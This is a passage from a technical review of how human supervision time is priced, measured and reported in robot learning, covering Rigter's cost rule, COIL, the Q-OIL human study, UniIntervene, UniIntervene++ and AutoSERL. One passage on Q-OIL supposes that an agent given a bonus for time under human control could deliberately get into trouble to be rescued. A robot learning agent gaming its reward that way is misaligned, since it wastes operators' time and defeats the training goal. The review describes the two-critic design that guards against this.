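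An agent that considers one observation at a time tends to stop too soon, since a single result rarely changes which option looks best. Krueger and colleagues' rule estimates how many observations in a row it would take to change this. The agent pays only if their total cost is low enough compared with the loss it expects from committing to the option that currently looks best. In simulations with prices of 2 and 50, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it performed more consistently across the two prices. Some alternatives did badly because they ignored the price.

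In longer tasks, the reward in some states is never worth the price of a query. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so knowing how good that position is can't improve any move. One of the methods Krueger and colleagues propose therefore estimates the value of knowing the reward for each state and action. It sets the number of queries in proportion to that value times the number of episodes left, divided by the price c, so doubling the price halves the number of queries.

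Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that a price per query leaves out the cost of keeping someone on call to answer immediately. They suggest letting the price vary with the situation, for example by having a person set it during training. An operator who is busy with another robot could then raise the price for the next ten minutes.

### Pricing failures in human time

In both SPARQ and active reinforcement learning, somebody has to decide how much reward an hour of human time is worth. Rigter and colleagues avoid this conversion by measuring both demonstrations and failures in human time. Each demonstration adds c_d, the time a person takes to give it, and each failure adds c_f, the time a person takes to recover the robot. They aim to minimise the total over all episodes.

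Before each episode, the program estimates the robot's chance of success, p, from the starting position. If the human always succeeds, as the experiments assume, the expected cost is c_d for a demonstration and (1 − p) × c_f for letting the robot try. The robot should therefore try when

p ≥ 1 − c_d/c_f

The actual rule gives the robot some benefit of the doubt when the estimate of p is uncertain, so that the program can find out what the robot can do. Rigter and colleagues ran 1,200 block-pushing episodes with a demonstration cost of 1 and three different failure costs. The figures are averages over 15 runs, with the thresholds and failures worked out from the published costs:

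| Cost of a failure | Chance of success needed for the robot to try | Human episodes | Failures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 281 | 116 | 629 |
| 5 | 80% | 332 | 98 | 820 |
| 7 | 86% | 421 | 92 | 1,067 |

The program requested more demonstrations as the failure cost rose. Raising that cost from 3 to 7 added 140 demonstrations and prevented about 24 failures, or roughly six demonstrations for each failure avoided. The extra demonstrations save human time if a failure takes seven times as long to fix as a demonstration takes to give, but not if it takes only three times as long. Total costs can't be compared between rows because each row uses a different failure cost.

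In all three cases, deciding case by case cost 7% to 15% less than giving a similar number of demonstrations at the start. This advantage disappeared on a simulated navigation task, where giving 130 demonstrations at the start cost 349 and the best case-by-case version cost 358. But 100 demonstrations cost 409 and 70 cost 517, so anyone using a fixed number would have had to guess it well, which a method that works from prices doesn't require.

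Rigter and colleagues also had a real robot drive through a partly closed door 400 times with each method. Both methods used 142 demonstrations, but deciding case by case led to about 60 failures instead of 75 and a total cost of 442 instead of 517. They ran each series of 400 only once, so chance could account for some of this difference.

More recent work sets separate prices for different kinds of help. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes COIL, a program for a robot that has a series of tasks to do. The robot can ask a person to do a task, to teach it a skill, or to state a preference, such as where an object should go. Teaching takes longer than doing a task once, but if teaching takes 100 seconds and doing the task takes 30, teaching saves time when there are at least four similar tasks and the robot learns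 the skill. Each time teaching fails, COIL lowers its estimate of the chance that the robot will learn, so it eventually hands difficult tasks to the person. Its total cost was 12% to 20% lower than that of the best alternative in simulations and 23% lower in tests with a real robot at a conveyor belt. That total includes human effort, penalties for mistakes and a charge for the robot's own work, so the percentages don't measure hours saved.

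### Which form fits, and who sets the number

The ratio suits a fleet with a fixed amount of work over a fixed period, where the only question is how much human help the fleet needs. The unit of time, the reward scale and the length of the trial all influence the result, even though the ratio seems to need no judgement about what human time is worth. Researchers who use it should fix all three before the experiment and publish R and H as well as the score.

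A budget suits a team that can't easily change its staffing. Whoever schedules the operators should set it, because they know how many hours are available and what else the operators have to do. Researchers who don't know this limit can publish an effort-performance curve instead.

A price suits work in which the amount of human help can vary, for example when a company pays remote operators by the hour. Whoever bears the cost of both the help and the failures should set the price. If one department pays the operators and another pays for broken goods, they have reason to prefer different prices. A factory can measure part of the price by timing how long its staff take to give a demonstration or recover a robot. But recovery time alone understates the cost of a failure that damages the robot or injures someone.

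When each extra unit of help adds less than the one before, a budget and a price can lead to the same decision. In the one-fleet example, a budget of 10 units and a price of four tasks per unit both lead to 10 units of help. The decisions differ once conditions change. If the robots improve until an extra unit adds only two tasks, a program with a budget of 10 may still use all of it, while one with a price of four would request less.

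*Physical AI* recommends reporting a cost per success that includes failed attempts and a share of the training costs, and stating clearly which costs it covers. It also warns that a single score can't capture all the trade-offs between methods. For comparing two methods, the break-even price is often more useful than a score, because readers only have to decide whether their own price is above or below it.

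## Whether a measured saving holds for real people and the whole project

A break-even price is only as reliable as the hours used to calculate it. Many published savings come from experiments where a program acted as the supervisor, or from measures that cover only part of the human work. Either can make a method look cheaper than it would be for a team using it.

### What a simulated supervisor leaves out

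Researchers use simulated supervisors because they treat every method alike and cost almost nothing, so an experiment can run hundreds of times. In research on learning from preferences, the usual simulated supervisor is a scripted teacher, a program that has access to the task's true reward, adds it up over each of two clips and picks the clip with the higher total. It differs from a person in at least five ways.

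A simulated supervisor answers without delay, whereas the people in Christiano and colleagues' experiments took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. When people supervise by taking control of a robot, delay also changes the correction, because the robot has already moved by the time they react.

A simulated labeler makes no errors. But if a person picks the wrong clip at random 10% of the time, each answer carries about 0.53 bits of information instead of 1. A program might then need about 1,300 answers to learn what it could have learned from 700 perfect ones. Answering them would take a person 66 to 110 minutes instead of 35 to 58.

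A scripted teacher always judges the same pair of clips the same way, but a person may judge it differently on Monday and Friday. Researchers can imitate this inconsistency by having the teacher choose at random, with the better clip more likely to be chosen. Under the formula that Christiano and colleagues used, the teacher errs 27% of the time when the clips' total rewards differ by 1 and 5% of the time when they differ by 3. But these errors are independent, whereas a person who misreads one kind of scene gets every such pair wrong, and asking them for more labels repeats the mistake.

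It doesn't tire. Its five-thousandth answer is as good as its first, which favours methods that need long sessions.

Finally, the scripted teacher always picks one clip over the other, even when one is ahead by only 0.001, a difference no person could see. Scripted steering is also more consistent than a person's. A person may grasp an object from the left one day and from the right the next, and a program that averages the two may send the gripper straight into the object, which doesn't happen with a scripted expert that always goes left.

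These differences can reverse a comparison. Suppose that, with a perfect teacher, method A needs 300 answers and method B needs 500. A saves answers by asking about close pairs, which people get wrong 25% of the time, while B asks about random pairs, which they get wrong 5% of the time. If the number of answers needed is inversely proportional to the information in each answer, A needs about 1,600 human answers and B about 700.

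Real data show smaller but noticeable effects. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) reviews research on a similar problem, in which people correct a program that outlines objects in images. Researchers often simulate these people's clicks. The RClicks project collected 475,544 real clicks and used them to build a more realistic simulation. Programs tested with it needed about 5% to 29% more clicks to reach the same accuracy than they did with the usual simulations. In robotics, Fleet-DAgger's large lead with simulated supervisors shrank to a narrow one when real people steered.

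### How eight people corrected a robot

*Q-OIL* tests these assumptions on takeovers during robot training. Eight people with experience steering robots remotely each supervised three simulated tasks while HIL-SERL trained the policy. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 timesteps, and people were in control for about 40,000 of them.

To judge the corrections, the researchers trained a strong reference policy and a critic for each task. The critic is a network that estimates how good an action is in a given state.

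People tended to step in after the robot had stalled or lost ground for a while, whereas many simulated supervisors react to single bad actions. The critic rated the robot's actions almost the same when people took over as when they didn't, which suggests that single bad actions did not prompt people to step in.

Participants' corrections were often poor. Depending on the participant, the critic rated the human's action above the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, where chance would give 50%. On average, a human correction left the robot about 3.2 times as far from finishing, in timesteps, as the best available action would have, compared with 1.9 times for actions in full demonstrations. In about 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than it was at the start of the takeover.

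The trained policies also often chose different actions from the ones people had demonstrated. Both the people and the policies succeeded fairly often, so the researchers think the two groups had found different ways of doing the same task.

That last finding is a reason to be cautious about the second. The critic learned from one reference policy's way of doing the task, so it may give a low score to a grasp from the other side that would have worked. The range of 51.8% to 69.9% therefore measures how often the critic scored people above the robot, which may differ from how often they helped. Even so, an experiment whose simulated supervisor always takes the best action assumes much better help than these eight people gave.

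### Does a better simulation predict what happens with people?

The researchers used these findings to build a more realistic simulated supervisor. If the critic's estimate of the robot's prospects has dropped by more than a set amount over the last nine timesteps, the supervisor takes over with a probability of about 0.6. Its corrections come from a half-trained policy that succeeds 50% to 70% of the time.

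The model still predicts individual takeovers poorly. On human data, it identified 61% of the timesteps at which people intervened, but only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted were real. A model based on single bad actions did worse on both measures, at 45% and 11%.

The more important test is whether simulated supervisors produce the same ranking of training methods as human ones. Four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, for a total of 48 runs. The researchers ranked the methods by final success, then repeated the experiment with three kinds of simulated supervisor. Only the new one gave exactly the same ranking as the people. The one that reacted to single bad actions favoured HG-DAgger, and the one that intervened at random made HIL-SERL look better than it was with people.

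HG-DAgger, which imitates the supervisor's corrections, was competitive with Q-OIL when the simulated corrections were perfect, but fell behind as they got worse. Testing with a perfect simulated supervisor therefore favours methods that imitate corrections closely.

Six methods can be ranked in 720 ways, so an exact match is unlikely to be pure luck. But it is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the methods, HIL-SERL and RLIF, failed to learn within the short training budget, and their relative order means little. A ranking also doesn't show how large the differences are. Method A could save five hours over method B in one experiment and five minutes in another, and the ranking would be the same.

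### Q-OIL on real robots

Q-OIL is also the name of the training method the researchers designed around these findings. It gives the agent a small bonus for each timestep under human control, which encourages it to explore the places people steer it to without copying every movement. If the bonus spread to the moments before a takeover, the agent would learn to get into trouble in order to be rescued. Q-OIL prevents this by using two critics. One includes the bonus and guides the policy, but its estimates of future reward come from the other, which is trained only on the task's own reward. The bonus has less influence as takeovers become rare.

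One person supervised a real robot arm on three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, undoing a shirt button and inserting a peg. The researchers report success rates 10% to 50% higher than with the comparison methods, and almost 30% less human effort.

They also used Q-OIL to improve a large pretrained robot model on two tasks that require two arms. The comparison method, BC+RL, is Q-OIL without the bonus.

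| Task | Method | Full task completed | Share of training under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | BC+RL | 0 of 30 | 25.2% |
| | Q-OIL | 15 of 30 | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | BC+RL | 3 of 10 | 23.8% |
| | Q-OIL | 7 of 10 | 10.7% |

The difference on the coffee task could be chance, since each policy had only ten attempts. The bottle result is too large to be chance, although another training run might turn out differently.

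The size of the saving depends on the measure. On the bottle task, the number of takeovers fell by 53%, from 36 to 17, but the share of time under human control fell by only 28%. If the two runs were equally long, the average takeover lasted about 50% longer with Q-OIL. Neither figure includes the 25 demonstrations used to prepare the robot model, or the time spent watching and resetting the bottle and backpack by hand.

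### What eight people can and cannot establish

A study of eight people can show that an effect is common if the effect is consistent. Suppose a method saves time for all eight. If it were equally likely to help or hinder each person, all eight results would go in the same direction less than 1% of the time.

Samples this small are much less informative about exceptions. If none of eight people is an exception, exceptions could still make up as much as 31% of the population they came from (the upper limit at 95% confidence). With four people the limit is 53%, and with one it is 95%. The 200,000 timesteps do not lower the limit, because they only add detail about the same eight people.

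Small groups also give imprecise averages. Suppose a method saves people 30% of their time on average, with a standard deviation between people of 20 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 13% to 47% with eight people and from about −2% to 62% with four. With one person, as on the single-arm tasks, it is impossible to calculate an interval that accounts for differences between people.

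The choice of participants matters as much as their number. All eight had steered robots remotely before. A factory that plans to use machine operators with an hour's training cannot assume they would correct the robot as well or notice a stall as quickly. The three I3L operators differed by a factor of two in their first round, even though two of them were experienced.

### Was the effort removed or moved?

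Three systems from 2026 let a program make most of the corrections, but each moves some of the human work to an earlier stage.

UniIntervene watches for a lack of progress. A value network estimates how close the robot is to success, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system keeps a running measure of risk:

Rₜ = (1 − Vₜ) Σ γⁱ (ε − ΔVₜ₋ᵢ)

Vₜ is the estimate at timestep t, ΔVₜ₋ᵢ is its change at each of the last eight timesteps, ε = 0.005 is the expected progress per timestep, and γ = 0.9 gives older timesteps less weight. If the robot is stuck at V = 0.3, the risk is about 0.02. If the estimate is falling by 0.02 per timestep, the risk is about 0.10. When the risk is too high, the system looks up a similar situation in its memory, finds a promising state that the robot reached soon afterwards, and steers the robot towards it.

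The value network learns from earlier successful and failed episodes, and the memory is also drawn from earlier episodes. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, searched those episodes for useful recoveries, found between about 3,600 and 41,000 candidates per task, and kept 120 or 240. A laboratory that already has such recordings needs no extra time to collect them, but if it has to collect them for a new task, the saving may disappear. In a two-hour training run, the drop in human control from 34.3% with HIL-SERL to 14.6% with UniIntervene saves about 24 minutes of steering, so collecting the earlier data would have to take less than 24 minutes for the first run to show a net saving.

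UniIntervene++ does not need this separate stage, because its scheduler learns during training when to use the policy, the demonstrated path or the task-specific routine. It also runs the policy alone at regular intervals to measure its progress. Lin and colleagues report that, across five tasks, people controlled 0.77% of timesteps, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL, and average success rose from 83.67% to 89.67%.

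Programs still corrected the policy for another 55% of timesteps. Without the task-specific routine, the trained policy never succeeded on either of the two tasks used to test this. On Ring Transfer, the longest task, training took 131 minutes. If HIL-SERL took as long, its operator steered for about 51 minutes, and UniIntervene++ removed almost all of that. If a programmer needs more than about 51 minutes to write and debug the routine, the programming takes longer than the steering it saves. A person also has to stand by, particularly early in training, when the policy may do something unsafe.

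AutoSERL, which works from a single demonstration, needs the least preparation. It stops correcting once the policy completes an episode with fewer than ten interventions. Liu and colleagues measured the shortest training time after which each policy succeeded in all 50 tests:

| Task | AutoSERL (minutes) | HIL-SERL (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 8 | 6 |
| Inserting a power plug | 8 | 8 |
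| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 |
| Hanging up correction tape | 25 | 60 |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 | 70 |
| Opening a drawer | 45 | 45 |
| Total | 154 | 237 |

HIL-SERL's operator had to be present for all 237 minutes. If someone had to stay beside the robot throughout to mark AutoSERL's successes by hand, AutoSERL reduced the time someone had to be present by about a third rather than eliminating it.

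AutoSERL's automatic corrections also carried over only partly to other tasks. When Lin and colleagues tested it on their own five tasks, people had to control an average of 14.29% of timesteps, ranging from 0.1% for inserting a tube to 33.55% for folding a towel. On Ring Transfer, the gripper sometimes closed without the ring in it. AutoSERL put the arm back on the demonstrated path but didn't reopen the gripper, so the robot reached the destination without the ring. Lin and colleagues developed a competing system, but their results fit Liu and colleagues' acknowledgment that one demonstration cannot show how to recover from many kinds of failure.

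| System | What replaces human corrections | What people still provide |
|---|---|---|
| UniIntervene | A learned recovery policy that steers towards promising states from earlier episodes | Earlier successes, failures and corrections, and a person on standby |
| UniIntervene++ | A scheduler that chooses between the policy, a demonstrated path and a written routine | Demonstrations, code for each task and a person on standby |
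| AutoSERL | Rules that keep the arm near one demonstrated path | One demonstration, two recovery points, suitable thresholds and success marks |

The size of a saving also depends on the baseline. The UniIntervene and UniIntervene++ papers both include a whiteboard-wiping task. HIL-SERL's operator controlled 30.5% of timesteps in the first paper and 63.11% in the second, with a success rate of 85% in both. UniIntervene's figure is 10.9% of timesteps in both papers, so its saving over HIL-SERL is 64% in the first and 83% in the second. A different operator or a stricter idea of when to step in could explain the change in the baseline.

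### A ledger for the whole project

To find out whether effort has moved, a team has to add up all of it. Here is an invented ledger for one trained policy, with no activity counted twice:

| Activity | Time | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 2 h | 29% |
| Success labels | 1 h | 14% |
| Resets | 1 h | 14% |
| Supervision, watching | 2 h 40 min | 38% |
| Supervision, in control | 20 min | 5% |
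| Total | 7 h | 100% |

A paper could accurately report this as "twenty minutes of intervention", or as an intervention fraction of 11% of the three hours of supervision. But those twenty minutes are only about 5% of the total human time. The table below shows how changing the method would affect that total.

| Change | Time in control | Total human time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 min | 7 h |
| The person steers for half as long | 10 min | 6 h 50 min |
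| A program makes every correction while a person watches | 0 | 7 h |
| A program makes every correction with nobody watching, after 4 hours of coding | 0 | 8 h |
| The robot calls for help, so nobody has to watch | 20 min | 4 h 20 min |

The two methods in which a program makes the corrections do best on time in control, but neither saves any time overall. The method that saves the most time overall leaves the time in control unchanged. Its real saving would be somewhat smaller, because the person needs time to respond to each request.

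Halving the steering time would cut intervention by 50% but total time by only 2.4%. Simplifying the demonstrations could easily save more time.

### Tuning, failed runs and later use

The ledger covers one successful run. The team can reuse the demonstrations and labels, but each further run needs another hour of resets and three of supervision. If the team needs two extra runs to find good settings and loses another to a loose cable, the total rises from 7 hours to 19.

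The number of runs a method needs depends partly on how sensitive it is to its settings. AutoSERL starts correcting when the arm is 2 cm from the path and stops at 5 mm. Liu and colleagues tried a smaller and a larger value for each threshold, and all four changes made training on the power plug worse. A team with a different robot may have to repeat such tests. Simulated supervisors can rule out bad settings before a person spends any time on them.

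Later use works in the other direction. If preparation takes F hours and each policy then takes v hours, the human time per policy over n policies is

F/n + v

Suppose a team now spends 7 hours on each policy, and a new system takes 10 hours to prepare but only 4 hours per policy. The new system saves time overall from the fourth policy onwards, but only if the team can reuse the preparation. A general tool for recording corrections may be useful for years, whereas a written routine for moving a ring is little help with folding a towel. For a task-specific routine, n is the number of times the team retrains a policy for the same task, which may be one.

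A team can also divide the human time by the amount of work the robot does. Seven hours spread over 10,000 insertions is about 2.5 seconds each. Over 100 insertions it is more than four minutes each, and a person could probably have done the job by hand in less time. The total must also include any time people spend helping the robot after training.

### What a fair study reports

Researchers working on image outlining have already met most of these problems, and Sporring describes several cases. In one, a physician used a program that learned from corrections to outline 933 hearts in CT scans. The last ten took 122 seconds each, compared with 421 seconds by hand, a saving of 71%. But the early hearts took longer, so the saving over the whole project was smaller. A robotics paper that reports only the intervention rate at the end of training likewise leaves out the supervision needed earlier.

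Counts can also mislead there. In a study of people correcting outlines in rounds, deciding that no click was needed still took about four seconds, and rounds with four clicks were faster than rounds with three. Later rounds took longer, probably because the remaining mistakes were smaller and harder to find. A supervisor who watches a nearly finished policy for rare failures may also take longer to find each one.

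Studies can fix this by logging time by activity. Training software already tracks who has control at each timestep. It could also record when each demonstration, reset and labelling session starts and ends, when the system requests help, and when the person first responds. People would have to log their time on coding, tuning and repairs themselves. If two activities overlap, such as labelling while watching, the study should count the minutes once and state which activity they were assigned to.

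The study should also report the number of people, their experience and the instructions they received. Results for each person are more useful than a single average. A cautious operator may steer twice as much as a relaxed one whichever method they use, so the fairest comparison is between two methods used by the same person.

The order in which people use the methods therefore matters. Suppose two methods are equally good and take an hour the first time someone supervises, but practice shortens the second session to 48 minutes. If everyone uses method A first, method B appears to save 20%. If half the people start with B, which researchers call counterbalancing, both methods average 54 minutes. One of the studies in Sporring's review compared two ways of labelling for equal lengths of time but always put the same one first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the result. Counterbalancing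 more methods requires more people. With six methods, as in the Q-OIL comparison, four people are too few for every method to appear equally often in each position.

Studies should also include all runs, with failures, abandoned sessions and tuning runs listed separately, and test the final policy without human help. In one of the image studies, five people used two programs that were equally fast, at 0.7 seconds per object. The program that produced better outlines during the session led to a model that did worse on new images.

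Researchers can use recordings of old sessions to compare how well two programs learn from the same corrections, but they need new sessions to find out how much help a new method would need. A different policy would have made different mistakes, and Sporring points out that replaying old corrections cannot show how people would have responded to those mistakes.

If twelve people each supervise two methods for four hours per method, the study takes 96 hours of their time. With the spread assumed earlier, it would measure the average saving to within about 13 percentage points. Few laboratories could run such a study for every variant of a method, but a laboratory could use a realistic simulated supervisor to narrow ten variants down to two and then test those two with people.
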